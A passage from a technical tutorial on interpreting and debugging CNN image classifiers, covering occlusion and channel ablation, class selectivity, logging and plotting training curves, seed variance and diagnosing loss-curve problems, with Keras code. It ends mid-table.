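They then used sparse autoencoders to find groups of channels that contribute together, and removed the channels in the group most closely related to a class. They had to remove fewer channels to eliminate the network's accuracy on the class than when they used groups based on activations. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left the others largely unaffected. These experiments are good evidence that a channel's estimated contribution is a better guide than strong activation to whether the output depends on it.

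### Covering parts of the picture

Another way to test dependence is to change the photograph. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded three things at each position: the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the total activation of one feature map in the fifth layer. They chose the map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

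Zeiler and Fergus show three examples. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face weakened the map and sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". If the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest map responded to text on the car, but the prediction depended most on the wheel. In the third picture, the strongest map responded to people's faces, while the prediction depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses several feature maps. The strongest map can therefore be a poor guide to what the prediction depends on, though three chosen pictures don't show how often this happens.

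This code repeats the test on the cats-versus-dogs network:

```python
k = last.mean(axis=(0, 1)).argmax()          # strongest map
size, step = 36, 12
corners = [(y, x) for y in range(0, 145, step)
                  for x in range(0, 145, step)]
covered = np.repeat(picture, len(corners), axis=0)
for n, (y, x) in enumerate(corners):
    covered[n, y:y + size, x:x + size] = 128     # grey square
final = keras.Model(model.input, picked[-1].output)
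means = final.predict(covered).mean(axis=(1, 2))
logit_map = (means @ w + b[0]).reshape(13, 13)
channel_map = means[:, k].reshape(13, 13)
```

If the network recognises the cat by its face, covering the face should raise the logit towards "dog". If covering the sofa has a larger effect, the network may be using a shortcut.

The square's sharp edges may activate channels that the photograph didn't. Repeating the test with a blurred patch or another colour shows whether this matters. A small square can also miss a cue that appears twice, such as an ear, because one is still visible when the other is covered. Since covering a face changes many channels at once, the test can't show which of them the prediction depends on.

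### Ablation

Ablation tests a channel directly by replacing its output with a fixed value:

1. Run a set of labelled pictures through the network and record the logits and predictions.
2. Run the same pictures up to the chosen layer, and replace the channel's whole feature map with the fixed value.
3. Run the remaining layers on the changed maps.
4. Compare the logits, the predictions and the accuracy on each class with the original results.
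5. Repeat the test with other channels from the same layer, as a control.

The cats-versus-dogs network is a simple chain of layers, so the code is short:

```python
layer = picked[6]                            # fourth convolutional layer
rest = model.layers[model.layers.index(layer) + 1:]
front = keras.Model(model.input, layer.output)

def p_dog_with(pictures, k, value):
    x = np.array(front.predict(pictures, verbose=0))
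    x[..., k] = value                        # 0, or the channel's mean
    for part in rest:
        x = part(x)
    return keras.ops.convert_to_numpy(x)[:, 0]
```

In a network with many classes, the logit of the correct class can fall without affecting the prediction if the other logits fall by the same amount. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* therefore also records the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and the share of predictions that change.

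The result can depend on the replacement value:

| Replacement | What the next layer receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No signal from the channel | Unusual if the channel is nearly always active |
| Mean over many pictures | The channel's usual level | May be a value that the channel rarely takes |
| Feature map from another picture | A real map that doesn't fit this picture | Varies from one draw to the next |
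| The constant that gives the lowest loss | The least harmful constant | Has to be fitted for each channel |

In the last layer of the cats-versus-dogs network, the effects of the first two replacements can be calculated from the weights. Replacing a channel with zero removes its whole contribution to the logit. For the channel described earlier, with a mean of 4.2 and a weight of 0.5, that contribution is 2.1. Replacing the same channel with its usual average of 4.0 removes only 0.1.

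In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that replacing channels with zeros did significantly less damage than replacing them with their means. They removed more and more channels from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and computed the means separately for each position in a map. One possible reason for the result is that zero is a common value after a ReLU. If a channel is zero on 95% of pictures and 10 on the rest, its mean is 0.5, a value it never takes. Zero would instead be the unusual value for a channel that always stays between 9 and 11.

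Research on language models usually treats replacing activations with zero as harsher than replacing them with their mean, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024). *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods in several language models. The damage they caused had a correlation of at least 0.988 in the models whose mean activations were near zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means were often far from zero. Both methods are therefore worth trying on any channel with a mean well above zero.

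### Why the damage can mislead

Large damage from disabling a channel doesn't prove that the prediction depended on what the channel computed, because any disturbance of the same size might have done as much harm. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this on whole blocks of layers. They replaced each block's output with its mean, and then applied a change of exactly the same size with the channels shuffled.

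In the smallest MambaVision network, removing one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost as much. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change, so the test can detect a difference when there is one. These results are for blocks and may not apply to single channels. A simple precaution when ablating a channel is to also ablate other channels from the same layer with a similar mean activation, for comparison.

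A channel may matter even if zeroing it barely changes the prediction, since another channel may do the same job. Suppose later layers compute 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) from two channels whose values, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either channel is set to zero. It falls to 0 only if both are, so testing the channels one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

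Real networks have a lot of this redundancy. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, a 2026 paper, ranked channels by how closely they were related to the tail in one picture of a Birman cat. With 70% of the channels removed, the class probability was 0.61 if the tail-related channels were removed first and 0.83 if the channels were chosen at random.

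Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, measured two properties of channels in three convolutional networks. One was how much information a channel's average activation carries about the margin of the correct class. The other was how distinctive the channel is within its layer, based on how strongly it responds to variation in its input and how much it overlaps with other channels. Distinctiveness more reliably predicted which channels the network could do without. A channel that carries a lot of information about the class can therefore be easy to remove if other channels carry the same information. In one of the networks, VGG-16, however, the size of the weights was the best single predictor.

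Removing channels together can reveal such backups, but the damage is often much larger than the total from removing each channel alone. When Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type from MambaVision, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the total from removing each block alone. When they made shuffled changes of the same size instead, the damage compounded much less, so most of the extra damage came from losing what the blocks computed.

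### The dispute over class selectivity

A channel that responds mainly to one class looks important in a grid. Morcos and colleagues tested whether it is, using a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the channel's average activation on its strongest class, and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A channel with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is 0 for a channel that responds equally to every class and 1 for a channel that responds to only one.

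Morcos and colleagues ablated channels one at a time and compared each channel's selectivity with the resulting rise in test loss. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, ablating selective channels was no more damaging than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, though they tested selectivity only for classes, not for features such as edges or fur.

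Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that overall accuracy hides the effect of removing a channel. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, removing a channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. With 365 classes of equal size, a 50-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

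More than half of the channels in the fifth layer caused a drop of over 10 points on at least one class when removed. Some large drops are likely by chance when one picks the worst of 365 classes, so it is important that the worst drops were smaller when Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of channels instead. A channel's selectivity predicted the size of its worst drop but was a poor predictor of overall damage, so the two sets of results are compatible. Similarly, in the audio model studied in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), switching off units specific to certain classes affected those classes more than switching off random units.

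Overall accuracy can hide an effect even with two classes. Suppose you set a channel in the last layer of the cats-versus-dogs network to zero, and its weight is positive. The channel's activations are never negative, so every logit falls or stays the same, and predictions can only change from "dog" to "cat". Accuracy on dogs might fall from 84% to 78% while accuracy on cats rises from 84% to 90%, which leaves overall accuracy at 84%.

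The training method also affects how much a prediction depends on one channel. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half of the fifth layer's channels during training, removing a single channel afterwards hurt performance on any one class much less. The cats-versus-dogs network applies dropout to its 512 averages, which amounts to switching off whole channels of the last layer. Its predictions therefore probably depend less on individual channels than they would without dropout.

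Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that ablation only tests a network that trained with the channel present, so it can't show whether networks need to learn selective channels. They added a term to the loss that rewards or penalises selectivity. Reducing selectivity raised the test accuracy of one network, trained on a small version of ImageNet, by over two percentage points. In another, trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about two points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. Networks can therefore classify well with few selective channels, but a network that has learned a bed detector may still depend on it to recognise bedrooms.

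## How to record and plot loss and accuracy

Unlike the earlier tests, which work on a finished network, training curves need data recorded during training, so you need to decide what to record before the run starts. In Keras, `fit()` returns the loss and accuracy on the training and validation sets for every epoch, which is enough for a quick plot. The Keras FAQ recommends TensorBoard, which draws the curves while the network trains. However, the default log doesn't include accuracy for each class, and Keras doesn't measure the training and validation values the same way.

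### What to log

A good log has the loss and accuracy for both sets, the accuracy for each class, and the learning rate, which is easy to forget. Andrej Karpathy's 2019 post *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* warns against copying a learning-rate schedule from other code. A schedule written for ImageNet might divide the rate by 10 at epoch 30. On a much smaller dataset, 30 epochs are far fewer steps, so the rate could drop to almost nothing before the network has learned much.

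This code records all of these for the cats-versus-dogs network:

```python
class Recorder(keras.callbacks.Callback):
    def __init__(self, sets):
        super().__init__()
        self.sets, self.rows = sets, []

    def measure(self, epoch):
        rate = self.model.optimizer.learning_rate
        row = {"epoch": epoch,
               "rate": float(keras.ops.convert_to_numpy(rate))}
        for name, (x, y) in self.sets.items():
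            p = self.model.predict(x, verbose=0)[:, 0]
            correct = np.where(y == 1, p, 1 - p)
            row[name + "_loss"] = -np.log(np.clip(correct, 1e-7, 1)).mean()
            row[name + "_acc"] = (correct > 0.5).mean()
            row[name + "_cats"] = (correct[y == 0] > 0.5).mean()
            row[name + "_dogs"] = (correct[y == 1] > 0.5).mean()
            row[name + "_p"] = p
        self.rows.append(row)

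    def on_train_begin(self, logs=None):
        self.measure(0)

    def on_epoch_end(self, epoch, logs=None):
        self.measure(epoch + 1)

recorder = Recorder({"train": (x_train, y_train), "val": (x_val, y_val)})
```

The labels are flat arrays with 0 for cats and 1 for dogs, and the training pictures are the originals, without random flips, rotations or zooms. The recorder runs if you pass `callbacks=[recorder]` to `fit()`. Training becomes perhaps a third slower, because the recorder runs all the training pictures through the network once more per epoch. If the training set is large, it is enough to evaluate a fixed random sample of it.

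The code also saves the probability for every picture in each epoch, which is only about 150,000 numbers for 3,000 pictures and 50 epochs. Google's guide to training pipelines recommends saving some individual predictions for debugging. It also recommends keeping the best few checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, because the best one is often not the last. A checkpoint of this network takes about 6 MB, so you can easily keep one per epoch.

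One measurement per epoch is fine for a small dataset. If an epoch takes hours, measuring every few hundred or thousand steps is better. Google advises against measuring at fixed time intervals, because an interruption or a slow connection would change the amount of training between measurements.

In PyTorch, people usually write the measuring loop themselves and can easily average the batches incorrectly. With batches of 64, the 2,000 training pictures make 31 full batches and one batch of 16. A plain average of the 32 batch losses gives each picture in the last batch four times as much weight as a picture in a full batch. Adding up the losses of all the pictures and dividing by 2,000 avoids this.

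### Checks before a long run

Mistakes in training code often produce no error message, and the network still trains but performs slightly worse than it should. A few quick checks catch many of these mistakes.

The starting loss is the easiest value to check. An uninformed classifier gives each of k classes a probability of 1/k, so its loss is ln k. This is 0.693 for two classes, 2.303 for ten and 6.908 for a thousand. With balanced classes, an untrained network should start near this value, usually a little above it because its random weights slightly favour one class or another. This loss has to be measured before the first training step, so the recorder has a row for epoch 0. The first value in Keras' own log already includes a whole epoch of learning.

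A starting loss much higher than 0.69 usually means that the logits are too large. If the untrained cats-versus-dogs network gives logits of about 0.02 or −0.02, removing the layer that divides the pixels by 255 makes every logit 255 times larger, about 5.1 or −5.1, because all biases start at zero. If half of these logits have the wrong sign, the average loss is about 2.6. A starting loss clearly below 0.69 on balanced classes is also suspicious, because random weights contain no information about the labels. The network may have loaded weights from an earlier run.

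The network should also be able to fit a handful of pictures almost perfectly. For example, you can train it on four cats and four dogs, without dropout or augmentation, until the loss is below 0.01. If the loss stays near 0.69, there is probably a bug in the training code. A low loss doesn't show that the labels are right, since a network can also memorise eight wrong labels. Plotting some pictures with their labels immediately before they enter the network helps to catch wrong labels.

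*A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* also suggests training the network once with every input set to zero, so that it can learn only how common each class is. If the network does no better when trained on real pictures, it isn't getting any useful information from them.

The validation set also needs checking, because Keras' `validation_split` option takes the last part of the data without shuffling it first. If an array holds 1,000 cats followed by 1,000 dogs, `validation_split=0.2` puts 400 dogs and no cats in the validation set. A network that always predicts "dog" would have a validation accuracy of 100%. The textbook's example avoids this by using separate folders.

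### Why validation accuracy can be higher than training accuracy

In the Keras log, validation accuracy can be higher than training accuracy even if nothing is wrong. One reason is that Keras averages the training values over all batches in the epoch, while the weights are still changing, but computes the validation values with the final weights of that epoch. For example, if accuracy is always the same on both sets and rises steadily from 50% to 70% during the first epoch, Keras logs 60% for training and 70% for validation.

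The same applies to the loss. The higher losses of the early batches raise the epoch's average; the Keras FAQ says they can bring it "down", which must be a slip. *Training Loss > Validation Loss?*, a page of machine-learning notes, suggests shifting the training curve half an epoch to the left, since its values are measured on average half an epoch earlier than the validation values. This corrects the timing but not the other differences between the curves.

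Dropout also makes the training values worse. Suppose two channels contribute 1.5 and −0.5 to the logit for a picture of a dog, and the bias is zero. Without dropout, the logit is 1.0, so the prediction is correct and the loss is 0.31. Dropout at a rate of one half switches off each contribution half of the time and doubles those that remain:

| Remaining contributions | Logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
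| Both | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| Only the first | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| Only the second | −1.0 | 1.31 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.69 |

The average loss is 0.55, and the network predicts "cat" in one case out of four. Augmentation has a similar effect, for example when a random zoom cuts off part of the dog's head. According to the Keras FAQ, penalties on large weights are also included only in the training loss. Adding `"binary_crossentropy"` to the list of metrics gives a curve for the cross-entropy alone.

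These differences can also hide overfitting. In *Train_loss at training is much more than the actual train_loss*, Seemant logged a training loss of 0.137 and a validation loss of 0.178 for an image classifier. When Seemant measured both again after training, the validation loss was the same but the training loss was only 0.0155, so the real gap was about four times as large as the logged gap.

The recorder avoids the mismatch because `predict()` turns dropout off, and both measurements use unmodified pictures and the same weights. If validation accuracy is still higher, the validation pictures may be a little easier.

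### Smoothing

The loss on single batches is noisy, so many programs plot an exponential moving average instead. With a weight of 0.9, the rule is:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × new value

This reduces noise but delays changes. If the loss suddenly drops from 2 to 1, the average after n more steps is 1 + 0.9ⁿ, which is still 1.35 after ten steps. The table shows the same drop with different weights. Its last column assumes the noise is independent across steps.

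| Weight | Average after 10 steps | Steps until it is below 1.05 | Noise remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 1.00 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1.01 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 29 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 1.90 | 299 | 7% |

The delay matters most for curves with one point per epoch. Suppose the validation loss falls by 0.01 per epoch until epoch 40 and then rises at the same rate. With a smoothing weight of 0.9, the lowest point of the smoothed curve is at epoch 46, so a checkpoint chosen from that curve is six epochs too late.

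Measuring loss and accuracy on the whole validation set is better than smoothing the results of single batches. You can plot the raw values for training batches in a pale colour behind the smoothed curve. A figure in the course notes *Lecture 10* shows both the raw and the smoothed loss, and marks each drop in the learning rate with a dashed vertical line. This is useful because the loss often falls abruptly at these points, where a smoothed curve is least accurate.

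### Choosing the axes

On a linear axis, the late part of a loss curve can look flat even if the loss is still changing a lot in relative terms. If the loss falls from 0.7 to 0.07 and then to 0.007, the second drop is a tenth as tall as the first on a linear axis, but equally tall on a logarithmic one. But a logarithmic axis also makes tiny differences look important, since a change from 0.002 to 0.001 takes up as much space as one from 0.8 to 0.4. A linear axis is therefore usually better for comparing training and validation loss, and a logarithmic one for checking whether a very low training loss is still falling.

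Plotting the error rate on a logarithmic axis can help when accuracies are high. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the number of errors, just as going from 80% to 90% does.

The horizontal axis can show epochs (passes through the training set) or steps (weight updates). In the cats-versus-dogs example, 50 epochs take 3,150 steps with a batch size of 32, but 1,600 steps with a batch size of 64. Epochs are better for comparing runs after the same number of passes through the data, and steps are better for comparing them after the same number of updates. If the training sets differ in size, an epoch also covers a different amount of data in each run.

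This code plots the two loss curves and the loss of an uninformed classifier:

```python
epochs = [row["epoch"] for row in recorder.rows]
for name in ("train", "val"):
    plt.plot(epochs, [row[name + "_loss"] for row in recorder.rows],
             label=name)
plt.axhline(np.log(2), color="grey", linestyle=":")
plt.xlabel("Completed epochs")
plt.ylabel("Loss")
plt.legend()
```

### How precise an accuracy is

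An accuracy of 90% on 1,000 pictures is an estimate of the accuracy on all similar pictures. If p is the accuracy and n the number of pictures, the usual 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 90% measured on 1,000 pictures has a 95% confidence interval of ±1.9 percentage points. With 100 pictures the interval is ±5.9 points, and with 10,000 it is ±0.6. Accuracies for single classes are less precise because they use fewer pictures. If 500 of the 1,000 pictures show dogs, a 90% accuracy on dogs has an interval of ±2.6 points.

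In the textbook's example, dropout and augmentation raised test accuracy from 78.6% to 83.9%. With 2,000 test pictures, the confidence intervals are ±1.8 and ±1.6 points, so the choice of test pictures is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The curve can wobble by much less than ±1.9 points from one epoch to the next, because every epoch uses the same validation pictures and the network usually classifies most of them the same way as before. The interval doesn't describe this wobble. Even a smooth curve is too high throughout if the validation pictures happen to be easy.

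### Repeated runs

Training the same network again usually gives a different accuracy because the initial weights, the order of the pictures, dropout and augmentation are all random. A seed is the number that determines the sequence of random numbers. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. The accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points, but the best (90.83%) was 1.82 points above the worst (89.01%), a difference that researchers often treat as a real improvement.

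Later evidence suggests that seeds differ little in intrinsic quality, contrary to what Picard concluded. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each and split the test set into two halves. The best quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Accuracy on the full test set had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, but Jordan estimated that accuracy on unlimited new pictures would vary by only about 0.03 points. So retraining until the test result looks good mostly finds a network that happens to suit those test pictures. Networks trained for only four epochs did differ in quality, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.52 points.

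For two classes, Jordan derived a simple formula for the variation between runs of equal quality:

standard deviation ≈ √(error rate / (2n))

With an error rate of 16.1% on 2,000 test pictures, this gives 0.63 points. Two runs of the cats-versus-dogs network could therefore easily differ by one or two points without either being better. The true variation may be larger because the training set is so small. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 3 points for ResNet-50 on a very small dataset, with both 8 and 80 runs. More runs don't reduce this spread, but they make the mean more precise, here lowering its standard error from about 1.1 points to 0.3.

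Three runs are rarely enough to compare two similar networks. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), two versions of a system differed by an average of 0.13 points over three seeds, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.17 to 0.90. Much of that width arises because three values give a poor estimate of the spread. If the difference between the networks has a standard deviation of s across seeds, the interval is about ±2.5s with three seeds, ±1.2s with five and ±0.7s with ten. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests starting with about ten seeds and using their spread to calculate how many are needed.

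Plotting each run as a thin line along with the mean lets readers see whether one unusual run is responsible for a difference in the means. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) shows individual results in its figures for this reason.

A fixed seed is still useful for debugging, since it makes runs easier to reproduce. In Keras, `keras.utils.set_random_seed(1337)` sets it, although results can vary on a graphics card because the order of some additions isn't fixed. But comparing two different networks by a single run of each isn't fair, even if both use the same seed. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that training is extremely sensitive to its starting point, so even a tiny change can lead to a network that makes different errors.

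Repeated runs matter more when the new pictures differ in kind from the training pictures. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated a standard deviation of 0.03 points in true accuracy on ordinary photographs, but 0.26 on sketches of the same classes. Other measures can vary even more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds in the share of inputs for which small changes provably don't alter the prediction.

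### When one class dominates

If 90% of the pictures show cats, a network can reach 90% accuracy by always predicting "cat". The table uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures to compare this network with one that has learned to tell the animals apart.

| | Cats correct | Dogs correct | Accuracy | Mean of the class accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "cat" | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 50% |
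| Trained network | 810 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 89% | 85% |

The trained network has lower accuracy but is clearly more useful if finding dogs matters. The mean of the class accuracies, often called balanced accuracy, shows this. An accuracy plot for unbalanced data should have a horizontal line at the share of the largest class.

The baseline loss also changes when the classes are unbalanced. If 10% of the pictures are dogs, a network that gives every picture a 10% probability of "dog" has a loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325. An untrained network usually still starts near 0.693, so a quick fall to 0.325 may only mean that it has learned how common each class is. To remove this part of the curve, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* recommends setting the final bias so that the network's initial predictions match the class proportions. Here, that bias is ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2.

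The accuracy on a rare class is also imprecise. In the table, the 80% accuracy on dogs has a 95% interval of about ±8 points. Google recommends logging the number of correct predictions for rare classes, since a 5-point improvement on a class with 20 pictures is one more correct prediction.

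## Diagnosing training problems from the curves

Several faults can produce loss curves of the same shape, so the curve usually only narrows down the cause, and a short extra run is needed to find it. The validation curve isn't worth interpreting until the training loss falls properly.

### Loss flat from the start

If the loss of the cats-versus-dogs network stays at 0.69, the learning rate may be too low, the optimiser may not be updating some layers, or the pictures may be blank by the time they reach the network. If it stays at about 8.1, the first steps may have been so large that the network now gives every picture a probability of 1 for "dog". The loss is then about 8.1 because half of the pictures are cats, and the recorder from the previous section caps the loss for each one at −ln 10⁻⁷ = 16.1.

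Rising accuracy with a flat loss suggests that the training steps go in the right direction but are too small. In *Training Neural Networks, Part I*, lecture slides for Stanford's course CS231n, Li, Johnson and Yeung (2018) train a small network on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate that is too low. The loss barely changes, yet accuracy rises to 20%, twice what guessing would give. They leave the reason as a question for the students. At the start, all ten class probabilities are close to 0.1. If a step raises the correct one from 0.100 to 0.101 and lowers the others slightly, the loss for that picture falls only from 2.303 to 2.293, but the picture now counts as correct.

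A more direct test is to measure how far one step moves the weights:

```python
batch = rng.choice(len(x_train), 64, replace=False)
before = [w.copy() for w in model.get_weights()]
model.train_on_batch(x_train[batch], y_train[batch])
for old, new in zip(before, model.get_weights()):
    if old.ndim > 1:                         # skip the biases
        print(np.linalg.norm(new - old) / np.linalg.norm(old))
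```

A ratio of exactly zero means that the layer is frozen or that no gradient reaches it. Li and colleagues recommend a ratio of around 0.001 and consider 0.01 roughly acceptable. Adam's first step is an exception because it moves almost every weight by the full learning rate. With Keras' default learning rate of 0.001 and default initial weights, the first-step ratios in this network are between about 0.01 and 0.06, so it is better to measure after a few hundred steps.

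Li and colleagues suspect bad initial weights when the loss stays flat for a while and then suddenly starts to fall. One of their examples is a ten-layer network with 500 units per layer and random weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each layer multiplies the typical activation by about 0.01 · √500 = 0.22, so after ten layers the activations are about three million times smaller, and the gradients are tiny too. You can check for this by printing the standard deviation of each layer's activations before training. It should not shrink or grow by a large factor from layer to layer.

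### Divergence

A loss that climbs well above its starting value, or turns into NaN, usually means that the learning rate is too high. The reason is easiest to see with one weight w and a loss of 5w². The slope is 10w, so a step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − 10η)·w:

| Learning rate | Each step multiplies w by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | Smooth descent |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | w changes sign at every step but still shrinks |
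| 0.25 | −1.5 | The loss grows by a factor of 2.25 per step |

The learning rate limit in this example is 0.2. It would be lower for a steeper curve, so a rate that suits one network can make another diverge. In the lecture's example, the loss became NaN at a learning rate of 10⁶ and still exploded at 0.003, which left a range of roughly 0.00001 to 0.001 to search. Li and colleagues also suggest stopping a run once the loss exceeds three times its original value, which is about 2.1 for two balanced classes.

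The other common cause is bad data, such as a NaN in an input array or unscaled pixels. You can tell the two causes apart by repeating the run with the same seed and a tenth of the learning rate. If the loss now falls, the rate was too high. If NaN appears at the same batch as before, the next step is to inspect that batch.

### Plateaus

A loss that falls and then levels off too high may have stopped because the steps are too large to settle into a minimum, or because a schedule has made them too small to make progress. Two short runs from the same checkpoint can test both explanations, one at a tenth of the current learning rate and one at three times the current rate. The steps were too large if the loss drops quickly at the lower rate, and too small if it falls faster at the higher rate.

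If neither run helps, the limit may be in the network or the labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, a network that recognises every animal perfectly, without memorising individual pictures, does best by giving the correct class a probability of 0.95 and the other class 0.05. Its average loss is −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.20. The pictures with the highest loss are a good place to look for wrong labels. With unbalanced classes, a plateau can also mean that the network has only learned how common each class is. The accuracy for each class would show this.

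### Spikes

A single spike in the batch loss is often harmless. If the network gives a picture's correct class a probability of one in a million, that picture's loss is 13.8, which adds 13.8/64 = 0.22 to the average of a batch of 64. In the cats-versus-dogs example, the last batch of an epoch has only 16 pictures, so the same picture would add 0.86. Spikes at the end of every epoch may therefore only reflect the smaller batch.

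A spike is more serious if training takes many steps to recover. Restarting from a checkpoint saved shortly before the spike, with the images in a different order, can help identify the cause. If the spike returns when a particular batch does, that batch probably contains a damaged or mislabelled image. If it returns with other images, the learning rate is the more likely cause.

In networks with batch normalisation, the validation loss can spike while the training loss stays smooth, because only validation uses the stored averages. One can check for this by using a copy of the network to measure the loss on the same pictures in training and evaluation modes.

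### Both curves poor

If training and validation accuracy are both low and close together, the network is underfitting, meaning that it hasn't learned even the training set. Li and colleagues tentatively suggest a larger network, but the run may instead have been too short. *Controlled Improvement and Error Analysis*, a set of course slides, recommends more training if both curves are still falling at the end.

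If the curves have flattened, the next step is to train once without dropout, augmentation or penalties on large weights. If training accuracy then approaches 100%, the network was large enough and the regularisation was too strong. The textbook's network is large enough, since it reaches nearly 100% on its 2,000 training pictures without regularisation. If training accuracy stays low, a larger network is worth trying, but the resized pictures are also worth checking. If a person can't tell the classes apart at 180×180 pixels, the network is unlikely to do well.

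When labels don't match the pictures, training accuracy usually still rises eventually, because a large network can memorise wrong labels, but validation accuracy stays near 50%.

### Validation results that look too good

Leaks between the training and validation sets often go unnoticed because people rarely question a high validation accuracy. Knowing what accuracy is plausible helps catch them. For the cats-versus-dogs task, Deep Learning with Python estimates that further tuning could bring a network trained from scratch on 2,000 pictures to about 90%. The best entries in the original 2013 competition reached 95% with more than ten times as much data. An accuracy of 97% is therefore suspicious for a new network trained from scratch on the small set, but not for a pretrained one, since the book reaches 98.5% with a pretrained network.

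The usual fault is that the same pictures are in both sets. If a fraction d of the validation pictures also appear in the training set, and the network has memorised them, then:

measured accuracy = d + (1 − d) · true accuracy

If a network's true accuracy is 80% and it classifies every duplicate of a training image correctly, a validation set with 30% duplicates raises the measured accuracy to 86%. Duplicates would have to make up 75% of the set to raise it to 95%.

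The textbook's code copies files 0 to 999 of each class into the training set, 1,000 to 1,499 into the validation set and 1,500 to 2,499 into the test set. No file is in more than one set, but different photographs of the same animal may be. Augmenting the pictures before splitting them is worse, because it puts altered copies of the same photograph in different sets.

Comparing file hashes finds exact copies. For near copies, you can compare the 512 averages from the last convolutional layer, using the `final` model from the occlusion test:

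```python
def describe(x):
    f = final.predict(x, verbose=0).mean(axis=(1, 2))
    return f / np.linalg.norm(f, axis=1, keepdims=True)

similarity = describe(x_val) @ describe(x_train).T
nearest = similarity.argmax(axis=1)          # closest training picture
suspects = np.argsort(-similarity.max(axis=1))[:50]
```

Someone then has to look at the 50 pairs, because two different tabby cats can also get a high score. If many pairs are real duplicates, the fix is to remove them from the training set and train again. Dropout and the timing of Keras' measurements can also raise validation accuracy slightly above training accuracy, so that gap by itself is not a sign of a leak.

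### A widening gap

Deep Learning with Python first trains its network for 50 epochs without regularisation, and the curves show a standard case of overfitting. Training accuracy climbs steadily to nearly 100%, but validation accuracy peaks at around 80%. Validation loss reaches its minimum after ten epochs and then stalls, while training loss keeps falling.

The second run adds augmentation and a dropout layer that switches off a quarter of the 512 averages. According to the book, overfitting should start later, so this run lasts 100 epochs.

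| | Without regularisation | With augmentation and dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 50 | 100 |
| Overfitting begins | About epoch 10 | Epochs 60–70 |
| Highest validation accuracy | About 80% | Above 85% |
| Test accuracy of the saved network | 78.6% | 83.9% |

The improvement is real, but these two runs can't show how much of it came from augmentation and how much from dropout. Separating the two effects would require two more versions, each with only one of the changes, and several seeds for every version.

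A gap between the training and validation curves can come from overfitting, but it can also appear because the validation pictures are of a different kind or the code prepares them differently. One way to check is to hold out a random tenth of the training pictures and train on the rest. If the network also does badly on the held-out tenth, it is overfitting. If it does well on that tenth but badly on the validation set, the training and validation pictures differ, and more dropout won't fix that.

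Li and colleagues suggest stronger regularisation when there is a big gap between training and validation accuracy. But the aim is higher validation accuracy, not a smaller gap. A network with 100% accuracy on the training set and 84% on the validation set is better than one with 75% and 74%. More data is often the best remedy. Training on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pictures shows whether validation accuracy is still rising as the training set grows.

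### When validation loss and accuracy rise together

Validation loss can rise while validation accuracy also rises. Here are ten validation pictures at two moments in training:

| | Correct | Their probability | Wrong | Their probability | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
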